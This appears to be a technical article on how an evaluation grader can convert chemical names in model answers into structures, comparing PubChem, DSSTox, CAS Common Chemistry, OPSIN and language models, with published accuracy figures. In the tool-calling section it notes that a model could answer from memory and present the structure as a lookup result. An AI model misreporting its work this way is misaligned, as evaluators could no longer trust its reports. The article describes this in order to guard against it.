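*PubChem 2025 update* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PubChem, a database maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, had 119 million compounds and 322 million substances from more than 1,000 sources. A substance is one depositor's record of a chemical. The depositor, which may be a chemical vendor, research database or screening laboratory, supplies the names and usually a structure. A compound is a unique structure that PubChem extracts from the substance records.

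*PubChemRDF* (Fu, Batchelor and colleagues, 2015) describes how PubChem links substance records to compound records. Its software first checks that the submitted structure makes chemical sense, with known elements and a plausible number of bonds on each atom. It then converts equivalent ways of drawing the molecule into one standard form. If two depositors' structures have the same standard form, both substance records link to the same compound. If a structure fails these steps, the substance gets no compound record.

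Compounds get their names through these links, so a search for a compound by name relies on what depositors wrote. In 2015, more than 70 substance records had the name "atorvastatin", the active ingredient of Lipitor. A shared name causes trouble only if the records link to different compounds, but depositors often disagree about which compound a name refers to.

Some depositors send PubChem names without a structure. With the depositor's permission, PubChem then assigns a structure automatically, based on the names. In June 2017, 10.3 million substances, or 4.5% of the total, had structures assigned this way. These structures aren't independent evidence of what a name means, because PubChem derived them from the names.

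### The vote on what a name means

PubChem has settled disagreements between depositors by a vote since 2011. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PubChem synonym filtering process using crowdsourcing*, tested four versions of the vote on the database as it stood in June 2017. The version in use works like this:

1. Each depositor gets one vote per name. If a depositor has attached the name to several structures, at least 60% of them must be the same, or the depositor's vote doesn't count.
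2. At least 60% of the voting depositors must agree on a structure. Two out of three is enough, and so is three out of five, but two out of four is not.
3. If they don't agree, the software repeats the count with looser definitions of "the same structure". It ignores isotopes, then compares only the main component of a salt or mixture, and finally considers only which atoms are connected.
4. If there is still no agreement, PubChem drops the name from its filtered list, which is the one that an ordinary compound search uses.

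Suppose four depositors submit "Lipitor", two with atorvastatin calcium, which is what the tablets contain, and two with atorvastatin alone. Neither structure reaches 60% of the vote. When the software compares only the main components, all four submissions match, so the name stays attached to both compounds. A name can therefore pass the vote and still return several compounds. "Vitamin B12", for example, had 22 after filtering, some of them mixtures and others differing only in stereochemistry.

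The vote can't check a name that appears only once, as 94% of the 137.6 million names in the 2017 data did. Most of these were catalogue numbers and computer-generated systematic names, which are unlikely to appear in a model's answer. But a rare trivial name with a single depositor also passes without confirmation from a second one.

### How a mistake becomes a search result

A vendor may enter a trivial name with the wrong isomer. The vote removes this error if several other depositors have the right structure, but if nobody else has deposited that name, the wrong isomer becomes the only search result.

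This protection fails when depositors copy from one another, which Kim and colleagues say happens too often. Ten copies of a mistake count as ten votes and can outvote fewer correct records. The vote measures only whether depositors agree, and PubChem has far too many compounds for its staff to check by hand whether the depositors are right.

PubChem handles these errors with lists of exceptions. When a user reports an error and the right structure is known, a white-list entry locks the name to that structure so later deposits can't change the link. If nobody knows the right structure, a black-list entry blocks the false link. The main PubChem search page applies these lists, but the older Entrez search system doesn't, so the same name can give different results in the two. An evaluator should record which search system the grader used.

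Depositors also fill the name field with things that aren't names. In the unfiltered data, 4,610 substances had the name "NULL" and 6,869 had "N/A". Another 7,081 had "NA", which some depositors used to mean "not available" and others to mean sodium. If a grader writes "N/A" when a model has refused to answer and then looks that up as a chemical, it could match one of these entries. The grader should test for a missing answer before the lookup.

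PubChem tries to filter out class names such as "ketones", and the names of plants, proteins and organisms. An empty result may therefore mean that nobody has deposited the name, that the vote failed, or that the filter removed the name. Searching the unfiltered names distinguishes the first case from the other two. This second search helps explain an empty result, but a grader shouldn't automatically accept a structure from it.

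### When a name returns several compounds

IUPAC's *Accessing PubChem through PUG-REST*, a tutorial on querying PubChem from a program, uses the painkiller Aleve as an example. An exact search for "aleve" returns naproxen, its sodium salt and the naproxen ion. The tablets contain the sodium salt, which releases the ion in water. Plain naproxen comes first in the results, so a grader that takes the first hit gets naproxen instead of the sodium salt.

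The harm is small in this case because normalising should turn all three results into naproxen. The grader can then accept the name without choosing between them.

A search for any name containing the word "aleve" returns seven compounds. The four new ones are less closely related:

| Extra result | Why the search finds it |
|---|---|
| Naproxen sodium with pseudoephedrine | Sold as Aleve-D Sinus & Cold |
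| Naproxen sodium with diphenhydramine | Sold as Aleve PM |
| Diclofenac sodium | One of its names is "Aleve Arthritis Pain Gel" |
| Pseudoephedrine hydrochloride | One of its names is "Aleve-D component pseudoephedrine hydrochloride" |

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that many countries regulate as a drug precursor. If a grader checked every result of the looser word search against a list of precursors, the search alone would cause it to falsely flag an answer that mentioned only an ordinary painkiller.

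### Sources with more checking

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes a stricter approach in its DSSTox database, which the public can search on the CompTox Chemicals Dashboard website. According to *EPA's DSSTox database* (Grulke, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the central rule is that each substance has one current CAS number, one preferred name and, where possible, one structure, and no other substance may share them. If a new record breaks this rule, there is almost certainly a mistake somewhere, though a record can follow the rule and still be wrong.

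The EPA team applied the rule in 2014 when it added records from three public databases. In the EPA's own registry of substances, 12.5% of the records had conflicting identifiers. The highest conflict rate was between PubChem and ChemIDplus, a database of the US National Library of Medicine, where 49% of about 205,000 overlapping records conflicted. These figures don't measure the error rate of today's PubChem name search, because the team used PubChem's unfiltered names, which made conflicts more likely, and PubChem has changed a great deal since.

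DSSTox excluded the conflicting records and assigned each of the rest a confidence level. *The CompTox Chemistry Dashboard* (Williams, Grulke and colleagues, 2017) lists five levels, two for records that experts checked and three for records that software added. The team estimated the error remaining in the software-added records by comparing them with overlapping records that people had already reviewed. The mismatch rate was 8.1% for the best of the three sources, 11% for the next and 16% for the last, PubChem. A grader that uses DSSTox should therefore store the confidence level with the structure.

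The Dashboard also grades the individual names of a substance. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2021), in *Sourcing data on chemical properties and hazard data from the US-EPA CompTox*, explain the three grades:

- **Valid:** a curator has checked the name, or naming software has generated it from the structure.
- **Good:** several public databases agree on the name.
- **Other:** the name has neither kind of support.

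They report that searches of the scientific literature are more reliable when limited to valid and good names. Their experience comes from a different task, but the same policy suits a grader, which can accept valid and good names and check any match on an "other" name against a second source.

The DSSTox curators' search tool labels results it found through a synonym or an old CAS number. If a name is ambiguous, the tool lists the possible records, and if it finds nothing, it reports that. Some substances, such as polymers and certain mixtures, have a record but no structure. A grader needs to keep the record number for these, so that it can distinguish a substance with no single structure from a name that wasn't found.

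CAS Common Chemistry, the free collection from CAS, is smaller but is the most authoritative source of CAS numbers, since CAS assigns them. Jacobs, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021*, say that it concentrates on consumer ingredients, commonly regulated chemicals, chemicals of concern and those that students meet, which makes it well suited to a hazard test. Its structures are slightly less reliable than its numbers, because CAS converts them from its own format, which can introduce errors. The licence permits only non-commercial use, which could be an obstacle for an AI company.

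Three other well-known sources differ mainly in coverage. ChEBI covers molecules of biological interest, and its staff manually check its top-rated entries. DrugBank covers approved, experimental, withdrawn and illicit drugs. ChemSpider gathers structures from many other sources, as PubChem does. The ChEBI and DrugBank counts in the table below come from *Consistency of systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (Akhondi, Kors and Muresan, 2012) and are too old to indicate current sizes.

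| Source | Size | Copy for offline use |
|---|---|---|
| PubChem | 119 million compounds (2025) | Yes, with all names |
| ChemSpider | 71 million compounds (2019) | Not in full |
| DSSTox | About 900,000 substances (2021) | Batch export |
| CAS Common Chemistry | Nearly 500,000 substances (2022) | Access by program, non-commercial use only |
| ChEBI | 21,367 manually checked structures (2012) | Yes, in 2012 |
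| DrugBank | 6,506 structures (2012) | Yes, in 2012 |

### Check digits and deleted CAS numbers

A model may give a CAS number along with a name or instead of one. The grader can test the number before looking it up, because its last digit depends on the others. Bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, has the number 80-05-7. Without the final 7, the digits from right to left are 5, 0, 0 and 8, and the grader multiplies them by 1, 2, 3 and 4:

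(5 × 1) + (0 × 2) + (0 × 3) + (8 × 4) = 37

The sum ends in 7, so the number passes. If someone swaps two digits and writes 80-50-7, the sum is 42 and the check fails. But some errors still pass. Changing the second zero to a 5 gives 80-55-7, and its sum of 47 also ends in 7. If a language model invented a number with a random last digit, the number would pass about one time in ten.

A CAS number that passes is only potentially valid. Grulke and colleagues accept it as definitely valid only if the commercial CAS database has a record for it. They also found that errors in CAS numbers in public sources most often come from confusing a compound with its salt, or one stereoisomer with another.

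Deleted numbers, like the old one for DDT, are a separate problem. CAS sometimes registers a substance twice, for example when it knows one of the entries only by a trade name. Once chemists establish that both entries are the same substance, CAS keeps one number and deletes the other. DSSTox contains tens of thousands of deleted numbers, and a single substance can have hundreds. CAS Common Chemistry lists them on the page of the current substance. A grader should replace every deleted number with the current one, both in the model's answer and in the reference list. Otherwise, two numbers for the same chemical will look like a mismatch.

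Official names change too. In May 2026, AICIS, Australia's regulator of industrial chemicals, changed "Guanidine, monohydrochloride" to "Guanidine, hydrochloride (1:1)" in its inventory because CAS had updated the name. The chemical and its CAS number, 50-01-1, stayed the same. A lookup table needs both names, since models will have learned from documents that use the old one.

### Whether one record agrees with itself

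A database record often contains a drawn structure, a SMILES string, an InChI and a systematic name. A grader can use these interchangeably only if they describe the same compound. In 2012, Akhondi and colleagues tested whether they do in five databases, including a sample of about five million PubChem compounds. They took the stored structure file, which lists the atoms and bonds, as the reference. They used one program to convert the file and the other identifiers to InChI, and counted how often the results matched.

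The table gives the percentage of matches with the structure file in the four databases that had all three identifiers. HMDB is the Human Metabolome Database, a collection of molecules found in the body.

| Database | InChI | SMILES | Systematic name | Systematic name, ignoring stereochemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugBank | 98.2 | 98.5 | 90.0 | 96.2 |
| PubChem sample | 97.7 | 97.8 | 87.2 | 97.2 |
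| ChEBI | 96.5 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 91.9 |
| HMDB | 89.3 | 37.2 | 55.7 | 84.8 |

The low SMILES figure for HMDB is almost entirely due to stereochemistry, since the figure rises to 98.3% when the comparison ignores stereochemistry. The figures for systematic names are harder to interpret because the program could convert only 38.1% of HMDB's names and 69.8% of ChEBI's, and the team left the rest out. Names that the program misread also counted as disagreements, so not every disagreement was an error in the database.

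PubChem did well partly because it calculates its SMILES, InChI and systematic names from the structure. These identifiers would still agree with each other if a depositor had supplied a trivial name that belonged to a different structure. The study therefore doesn't show how reliable PubChem is for names like "penbritin".

Links between databases were less consistent. When a record in one database pointed to a record in another, the two structures matched in 25.8% to 93.7% of cases, depending on the pair. The lowest figure was for links from a US collection of approved drugs to PubChem. Many records in that collection pointed to several compounds; among those that pointed to only one, 79.3% matched.

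All of this data is from March 2012, and the databases may have corrected much of it. A grader should still calculate its own InChIKeys from the structure in the record and the structure of the reference answer. If it combines several databases, it should compare their structures directly and not trust the links between them.

### A live service or a frozen copy

A grader can send each name to a public website or search a local copy of the database. The website takes less setup and includes recent corrections. But PubChem's *Programmatic Access* page gives a limit of five requests per second, so 10,000 names take over half an hour. Requests time out after 30 seconds, and the server may return an error during maintenance or heavy use. A badly written grader could record such an error as "no such chemical" and mark a correct answer wrong.

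Repeatability is a stronger reason to prefer a copy. Depositors keep updating their records, and a few new deposits can change the outcome of a vote, so the same model answer could get different grades in March and June. The format can also change while the chemistry stays the same. Ranke (2025) had to adapt a program in October 2025 because PubChem had renamed its SMILES fields. A grader that requests a field by its old name may get no structure, even though the name search worked.

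Online services can also close. ChemIDplus content has been available only through PubChem since December 2022, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's notice *ChemIDplus and the Drug Information Portal Content Available From PubChem Only* (2022). Certara (2025) set 31 December 2025 as the closing date for its Chemicalize Pro services, which included a compliance checker that other programs could call. An evaluation that depended on either service would need rebuilding before anyone could repeat it.

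Every live query also sends a chemical name to someone else's server. One name reveals little, but thousands from the same address could show what a hazard test covers and which answers the models gave. If the questions are confidential, this alone is enough reason to work offline.

Anyone can download PubChem's filtered and unfiltered names in bulk, so keeping a frozen copy is practical. The evaluator should save the download date with the results. The copy will become outdated and need replacing periodically. As with OPSIN, the evaluator should rerun saved answers before switching to a new copy.

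### Search rules and multiple sources

Exact search is the safer default, after light tidying of the names. In their study of PubChem's names, Kim and colleagues converted all letters to capitals and all brackets to round ones before comparing. A grader can do the same to the answer and to the stored names. Broader searches are better suited to people than to an automated grader. For example, searching the CompTox Dashboard for "conazole" lists many chemicals with that fragment in their names, which helps a chemist explore a family but can't identify one member of it.

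Short names can be ambiguous even in an exact search. "CLA" can mean the antibiotic clarithromycin or a form of chlorophyll, and "DNA" can stand for dinitroaniline. It makes sense for a grader to require a second piece of evidence for any abbreviation, such as a full name elsewhere in the answer.

Using several sources helps only if they are independent, and these databases take much of their data from one another. By 2014, PubChem had absorbed almost all of ChemIDplus. The EPA has since deposited DSSTox data in PubChem, and PubChem uses CAS Common Chemistry to check its CAS numbers. If PubChem and DSSTox agree on a name, one may have copied it from the other. A disagreement is more informative because it shows that the two use the name differently.

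The grader could first try CAS Common Chemistry and the valid names in DSSTox, then PubChem's filtered names for any names still unresolved. It should normalise all the structures it gets back and remove duplicates. If one structure is left, the grader can accept it. If several are left, it should abstain and keep the whole list, because the order of the results doesn't show which structure the name in the model's answer refers to.

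## Asking a language model for the structure

A parser and a database together still leave some names unresolved. The tested model may mix two naming systems, bury the name in a phrase, or use a form that no depositor has recorded. A language model will attempt any of these, and a grader can use one in three ways:

1. The model writes the structure itself, for example as SMILES.
2. The model rewrites a messy name as a clean one, and a parser or database converts the clean name.
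3. The model calls the parser and the databases, and chooses among their results.

Suppose an answer contains "4'-hydroxy acetanilide, i.e. APAP", which means paracetamol. A model could write the structure itself, as `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, or it could write only the name "paracetamol", which is then looked up in PubChem to get the structure. A model with tools might send "4'-hydroxy acetanilide" to OPSIN, look up "APAP" in PubChem, and compare the two results.

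When the model writes the structure itself, the rest of the grader has nothing to compare it with. With rewriting and tool calling, a tool produces the structure, so the model can't misplace a bond, though it can still pick the wrong name or the wrong result.

### Why writing a structure is error-prone

To convert a name to a structure, a model has to work out the molecule's graph and then write it out correctly. SMILES makes the second step awkward because the model has to pick a starting atom, follow the bonds in one continuous path, put each branch in parentheses, and close each ring on the right atom.

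The correct string for aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. If a model leaves out one ring carbon and writes `CC(=O)Oc1cccc1C(=O)O`, RDKit rejects the string because five ring carbons can't pair off into double bonds. If the model instead writes `CC(=O)Oc1cccc(C(=O)O)c1`, RDKit accepts the string and the formula is still C9H8O4, but the acid group has moved one place round the ring, so this is a different compound.

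Published tests of name-to-structure conversion cover general-purpose models from 2025 and early 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably do better. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models with a published score, got 0.55 out of 1 for turning systematic names into SMILES and 0.40 for the reverse in *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (Chennakesavalu, Shmilovich and colleagues, 2026). The paper's reward for such tasks gives partial credit for a similar structure, so 0.55 may overstate the share of exactly right answers. Later versions of a model generally beat earlier ones on the paper's harder chemical tasks, with the largest gains in the Claude family.

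### The MolJSON study

The most detailed test is from May 2026. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, wanted to know how much of the difficulty comes from the output format. They designed an alternative to SMILES called MolJSON, which lists a molecule's atoms and then its bonds. For acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, a simplified version of the list looks like this:

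- atoms: C1, C2, O1, O2
- bonds: C1 to C2 single, C2 to O1 double, C2 to O2 single

The entries can be in any order, and the model can use any labels for the atoms. GPT-5 sometimes used labels such as "C_acyl", which show the part of the name an atom came from.

The team used 9,201 molecules added to PubChem between 1 October and 22 December 2025, after the release of GPT-5, so they were less likely to be in its training data. The molecules had 10 to 30 non-hydrogen atoms and up to three rings, and the team sampled evenly across sizes and ring counts. GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort and without tools. An answer counted as correct only if it gave exactly the same molecule.

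| Given | Asked for | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic name | SMILES | 43.7% |
| Systematic name | Atom-and-bond list | 71.0% |
| SMILES | Systematic name | 43.5% |
| SMILES | Atom-and-bond list | 92.3% |
| Atom-and-bond list | SMILES | 48.3% |
| Atom-and-bond list | Systematic name | 50.3% |

GPT-5 correctly listed every atom and bond for 71% of the names, so it could work out the whole molecule from at least that many. Yet it produced the right SMILES for only 43.7%. Most of this gap must come from writing the SMILES, because GPT-5 got only 48.3% right even when it started from the finished list of atoms and bonds instead of the name.

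Two further tests separated reading from writing more clearly. In the reading test, GPT-5 had to count the bonds on the shortest path between two halogen atoms, so its answer was only a number. It got 92.2% right from SMILES and 82.7% from systematic names. In the writing test, it could produce any molecule that met a set of constraints. It succeeded 95.3% of the time with atom-and-bond lists, 76.3% with systematic names and 64.0% with SMILES.

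Other results are consistent with this. Georgia Tech reports that GPT-5 scored 86.2% for recognition and 43% for generation on MolLangBench, a benchmark of molecular structure tasks. BLOPIG's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence* reports that the model made one mistake on an earlier set of 108 shortest-path questions.

Size and rings affected the two steps differently. Among molecules without rings, accuracy fell as the number of atoms rose, and it fell much more for SMILES than for lists. This suggests that GPT-5 could still read long names but made more mistakes writing out the structure. Rings also made the names harder to read, especially fused rings, which share a bond, like the two in caffeine. In the shortest-path test, GPT-5 scored 96.9% when given the names of molecules without fused rings and 66.2% when the molecules had them. Given the atom-and-bond list instead,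 it scored 98.5% on both groups.

If a grader has to let a model write a structure, these results favour asking the model for a list of atoms and bonds and using ordinary code to convert it to SMILES. Asking for an InChI would be worse. In 2,100 attempts, GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, produced 36 valid InChI strings, of which 30 were methane and none was correct. An InChIKey is even less suitable because it is a hash, which a model would have to remember.

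The advantage of lists may not hold for every task. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), models built molecules from prose descriptions and did better with SMILES and systematic names than with the other formats. When GPT-5.4-Mini used MolJSON, its molecules had an average similarity of only 0.30 to the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The descriptions contained fragments of systematic names, which gave names an advantage. Evaluators should therefore compare formats on the model they plan to use.

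The MolJSON study also leaves out many of the molecules and names a grader meets. It excluded molecules with stereochemistry, salts, isotope labels and inorganic elements, and MolJSON has no field for stereochemistry yet. All the names were systematic, so the study didn't test names like "aspirin" or "APAP". The closest figures for common names come from Hu and colleagues, whose models got at most 56.6% of the SMILES right on a test with only 30 structure questions. More reasoning effort or a newer model would probably raise the scores in both studies.

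Even so, a much better model would improve little on OPSIN for names like the ones in the MolJSON study. OPSIN already converts about 99% of PubChem's computed names correctly, and it gives the same result each time.

### Models trained for the task

Specialised training can produce much higher scores. *BioMatrix* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters, converted 92.83% of systematic names to exactly the right SMILES. A version with 1.7 billion parameters converted 87.22%.

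Such a score depends heavily on how close the test molecules are to the training data. In *MolReps*, Deng and Morris (2026) trained a small open model on 200 molecules to convert between SMILES, names and other formats. Its accuracy rose from 4% to 75% on new questions about those molecules, but went from 3.9% to 3.1% on 20 molecules that were new to it. The model had learned the 200 molecules rather than how to convert between formats in general. A grader needs the converter most for unfamiliar names, so an evaluator should test a specialised model on molecules outside its training data.

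Before reasoning models arrived, general-purpose models could hardly turn SMILES into systematic names. Their near-zero scores are weak evidence of how well current frontier models perform, though small open models can still score that low. Researchers also trained neural networks specifically to translate between structures and names, but *NISPO* reports that at least one of these is no longer publicly available.

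### Rewriting the name for another tool

Rewriting the name avoids the hardest step, because the model never writes a structure. It also makes some mistakes visible. OPSIN will often reject a garbled systematic name, and the lookup will find nothing for a trivial name that nobody uses.

The model may rewrite a name into a valid name for a different chemical, and the parser or database will then return the wrong structure with no sign of an error. The instructions should therefore limit the model to removing surrounding words, repairing spacing and brackets, and separating two names that the answer has run together. Translating a common name into a systematic one is riskier. Even the best model that Hu and colleagues tested got more than a fifth of these translations wrong, and a database can look up the systematic name instead.

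The grader should store the original name beside the rewritten one. If the two differ by more than punctuation or word order, it can require a second source before accepting the structure. It should also try the original name first, because rewriting a name that the parser or the database can already resolve can only introduce errors.

### Letting the model call the tools

A grader can combine a parser and a database without a language model. *Bi-semantic Chemical Embedder for Joint Representation Learning of SMILES and Natural Language* (2026) describes a fixed chain for labelling chemical texts. One program finds the chemical names, OPSIN converts those it can, a PubChem lookup handles the rest, and RDKit discards any structure with impossible bonds. Every name follows the same route, so it is easy to trace where a structure came from.

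A model that calls the tools can depart from the route when a name requires it. For example, it might look up each ingredient of "Excedrin", which is a mixture, or try a different database after an empty result. The tools also make up for its weakness in writing structures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 on the "SMILES Lookup" task of the ChemGraph leaderboard for chemistry agents, compared with the 0.55 for writing SMILES from names. These are different tests with different molecules, so the comparison is rough.

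The model's judgement is a weak point if two tools disagree or a tool returns the wrong structure. Saadi and Wang gave six open models the SMILES of one drug and the name of another, then asked what the molecule was. The models identified it as the named drug 60.4% to 86.8% of the time, and as the drug in the SMILES at most 1% of the time. A model like this would tend to accept whatever structure a database attached to a name. A frontier model may well be more careful, but the grader can use ordinary code to compare structures.

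The model should return the number of the tool result it has chosen instead of retyping the structure. The grader can then take the structure directly from the tool's output, so a copying error can't change the molecule. The grader should also check that the model called a tool, since it could answer from memory and present the structure as a lookup result.

### Names that belong to no drug

A converter should return no structure for a name that refers to nothing. A database does this easily because it has no record of the name. A language model is more likely to give a structure anyway, especially if the name looks right.

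*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented drugs. The team took 653 of the standard stems that show a drug's family, such as -cillin, from an American Medical Association list. They joined each stem to a made-up beginning to make names like "dimicillin", and searched the web to check that none was a real drug. For comparison, they also made words with no real stem, such as "dimiglimto".

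Ten models answered multiple-choice questions that offered "non-existent drug" as an option, and patient-style questions about whether the drug was effective for a certain condition. The models accepted invented names with real endings as drugs more often than fully made-up words, and usually described them as having the properties of the drug family that the ending suggests. In the multiple-choice test, the effect was stronger in larger models. It also appeared when the team asked only "What is…?", and even with names built on everyday words, such as "tablecillin".

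Only 1.8% of the Gemini 3 Flash answers that treated an invented drug as real expressed any doubt, compared with 27.1% and 33.6% for two small open models. When three small models had to explain their multiple-choice answers, they rarely mentioned the name's ending, even though it was the only informative part. A converter's stated confidence or reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether it recognised a name.

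The study's questions were about medical uses, not structures, so it doesn't measure how often a model would write SMILES for "dimicillin". But one result suggests that it could happen. The team examined 70 answers that had accepted an invented drug and found that 79% contained facts about real drugs, commonly because the model treated the invented name as an alias or brand name of a real one. If the reference answer is ampicillin and the tested model replies "dimicillin", a converter that treats that name as another name for ampicillin will return ampicillin's structure, and the grader will give full marks for a drug that doesn't exist.

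Models can confuse real drugs in the same way. One small model described antazoline, an antihistamine in eye drops, as if it were naphazoline, which narrows blood vessels. If a model made that substitution when rewriting a name, the database would return an accurate record for the wrong drug.

Asking the models to reason before answering made them accept fewer invented drugs but also reject slightly more real ones. In a converter, this would mean higher precision and somewhat lower recall.

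A stricter safeguard is to require a database record for any trivial, generic or brand name. Without one, the grader can't tell whether a language model's structure comes from an obscure document or is made up, so it should treat the structure as a suggestion for a chemist to check. An evaluator can also mix invented names into the model's test set and count how often the model abstains, because without such names a model that always answers will look better than it is.

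### When a synonym replaces the usual name

A reliable converter should return the same structure for "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen". There is little direct evidence on whether language models do this, but some studies have swapped names in other tasks.

In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether two drugs interact. To check for memorisation, they replaced the drugs' usual names with synonyms, and the results changed only modestly, which is mildly reassuring. But four of the benchmark's five prompt styles also supplied other information, such as similar molecules or shared enzymes, so a model could often have reached the same answer without recognising the name. Open models without extra training were also close to guessing on the hardest drug pairs, so changing the names could have had little effect on those results.

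Replacing a trivial name with a systematic one has a much larger effect. Saadi and Wang asked seven models what each of 896 approved drugs treats. The largest model, Qwen2-72B, was right 43.5% of the time with the trivial name and 9.5% with the systematic name. When asked whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, it did better with the systematic name (88.6%) than with the trivial one (71.0%).

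Documents about a drug's use mostly call it by its common name, which probably explains the first result. The systematic name, however, describes the rings. A grader that uses a model to judge an answer should therefore supply the common name as well as the structure. In Saadi and Wang's tests, adding the common name to the SMILES recovered more than 90% of the accuracy that the models lost when given only the SMILES.

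An evaluator can run a swap test on the converter itself by asking it for a medicine's structure under several of the names listed in PubChem and DSSTox, then comparing the InChIKeys. Any disagreement proves that at least one structure is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model can give the same wrong structure for every name.

### Checking the structure a model writes

RDKit can check whether a SMILES string describes a possible molecule, which catches broken strings but few of the errors that matter. With *BioMatrix*, 99.75% of the strings were valid and 92.83% were correct, so about 7% passed this check but were still wrong. When Deng and Morris trained a small model, its share of valid outputs on unfamiliar molecules rose from 20% to 58%, while its accuracy fell slightly.

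A stricter check uses code to compute the molecular formula of the model's structure and compare it with a formula from another source. It catches a missing carbon or an extra oxygen, but not the misplaced acid group in the aspirin example, because moving the group doesn't change the formula.

The check also depends on the second formula being reliable. The grader can use a formula or molecular weight stated in the answer. A formula that a model works out from the name may be less reliable than the structure it is meant to check. The smaller version of *BioMatrix* got 87.22% of the structures right but only 79.45% of the formulas, which means many mismatches would have been false alarms caused by a wrong formula. The larger version got 94.09% of the formulas right, slightly more than its structures. When the same model produces both, it can also misread the name and get both wrong in the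 same way, so they match and the error goes undetected.

Another check is to run the model several times and accept a structure only if the runs agree. Hu and colleagues drew eight answers to each question, but averaged the scores instead of filtering by agreement. How well agreement works depends on whether the model's errors are random or systematic.

Suppose a model gets 70% of names right on any one run. If its errors are random and two wrong structures never match, two runs will agree on 49% of names, and all of those will be right. But suppose the model always gives the same wrong structure for 10 names in every 100, perhaps because they contain a ring system it misreads. To average 70%, it must get each of the other 90 names right about 78% of the time. Two runs will then agree on about 64 names, of which 54 are right and 10 are wrong, so precision falls from 100% to 84%.

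Requiring more runs to agree makes this worse. If all five runs must agree, only about 26 right structures pass, along with all 10 wrong ones, and precision falls to 72%. Taking the most common structure from many runs keeps more of the right answers but still can't remove the 10 systematic errors. GPT-5's trouble with fused rings suggests that real errors are at least partly systematic.

The grader can also check the structure by converting it back to a name. This adds little for a systematic name, since OPSIN can convert the original directly. For a trivial name, a model would have to identify the drug from its structure in a separate run, without being given the original name. The models in Saadi and Wang's study could do this for only 0.1% to 12.0% of drugs, so the check would have rejected nearly every correct structure.

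A database can do a better job of checking the model's structure against the original name. The grader computes the structure's InChIKey, finds the matching record, and searches its synonyms for a close variant of the original name, since the first lookup should have found an exact match. A rule-based naming tool such as *NISPO* can help a chemist review doubtful cases. It writes a systematic name for the model's structure in about a hundredth of a second, and the chemist can read this more easily than SMILES.

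### Models that share each other's mistakes

Some evaluators use one language model to check a structure given by another, but the two models may make the same mistakes. If the tested model invents a plausible drug name and the grading model also treats it as real, the models agree and nobody checks the answer further.

Choosing a model from a different company may help less than it seems to. The ten models that Mo and colleagues tested came from several developers, and familiar name endings influenced answers across the group. In two open models from different developers, the team traced the effect to similar early and middle layers. A likely reason is that drug name endings are regular, so any model trained on medical text will learn the pattern. Neither Mo and colleagues nor Saadi and Wang measured how often two models fail on the same name. An evaluator would need that figure, and could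 estimate it by running both models on a few hundred names with known structures and counting the shared errors.

Mistakes shared by the two models matter less if the judging model doesn't have to supply any chemistry. Mo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide whether each answer had treated the drug as real, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.3% of 300 cases. That task required only understanding the answer's text. Judging whether a structure matches a name requires knowing the correct structure, so a judge that has learned the same error as the first model will accept the wrong one.

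Parsers and databases fail for different reasons than language models do. OPSIN doesn't guess what "dimicillin" probably is, and PubChem either has a record of a name or doesn't. Agreement between a model and one of these tools is therefore better evidence that a structure is correct than agreement between two models, although a model may have learned a database's errors from its training data.

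## Trivial names, brand names and misspellings

In early December 2011, Lowe went through a week of logs from OPSIN's web service to see why some requests had failed. The requests came from 171 internet addresses, and some users had sent thousands of names automatically. The vast majority of failures were trivial names missing from OPSIN's vocabulary (such as drug names), spelling mistakes, names in other languages, and strings that weren't names, such as SMILES and molecular formulas. Only a few were due to gaps in OPSIN's handling of systematic nomenclature.

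Lowe gave no percentages, and OPSIN's vocabulary has grown since then. But a better grammar would help little with these names, so a grader that relies on a parser will still encounter them. A chemist would often know at once which molecule the writer meant.

Strings that aren't names are the easiest to handle. The grader can pass a SMILES string straight to RDKit and treat a formula as a clue. Short strings need care because some can be read as either. For example, `CO` is carbon monoxide as a formula and methanol as SMILES.

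### Why no rule recovers a trivial name

The name "morphine" comes from Morpheus, the Greek god of dreams, and no part of it describes the drug's structure. Chemists chose the name in the early nineteenth century, about a hundred years before they worked out how the atoms were joined.

Generic drug names are more regular, but not regular enough to work out a structure from the name alone. *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, 2015) analysed 7,987 of the generic names that the World Health Organization oversees, including the stems that mark related drugs. Ampicillin and amoxicillin share the stem -cillin, and the "ox" in amoxicillin suggests its one extra oxygen atom, but the name doesn't show where that atom is attached.

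People most need short names for the chemicals they mention often. The systematic name of sucrose (table sugar) is 120 characters long. Well-known drugs and poisons also have short names, such as "heroin" and "sarin", and the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention print "Sarin" beside the systematic name. The more notorious a chemical is, the more likely an answer in a hazard test is to use a name that software can convert to a structure only by looking it up. OPSIN's 99% on computed names from PubChem is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle such answers.

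The number of trivial names in common use is limited. In *LeadMine*, Lowe and Sayle (2015) describe a program that finds chemical names in text. They made a dictionary of 11,397 drug names by hand and filtered about 100 million PubChem names down to 1.48 million useful ones. The filters removed catalogue numbers, names of three characters or fewer, and oddities such as "AstraZeneca", a drug company listed as a chemical's synonym. The program also added variants, such as "Bisphenol-A" for "Bisphenol A".

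An evaluator could start with a much smaller table of the names printed in the control lists and the generic names of common medicines. Someone should check each structure by hand, including its stereochemistry. Lowe warns that databases often list several structures with slightly different stereochemistry under the same trivial name.

### What a brand name stands for

Some brand names, such as Excedrin, refer to mixtures, and the ingredients can vary between products of the same brand. Excedrin's migraine tablets contain aspirin, paracetamol and caffeine, while its tension-headache tablets contain only paracetamol and caffeine. The correct result for such a name is a set of structures, which depends on the product the answer refers to.

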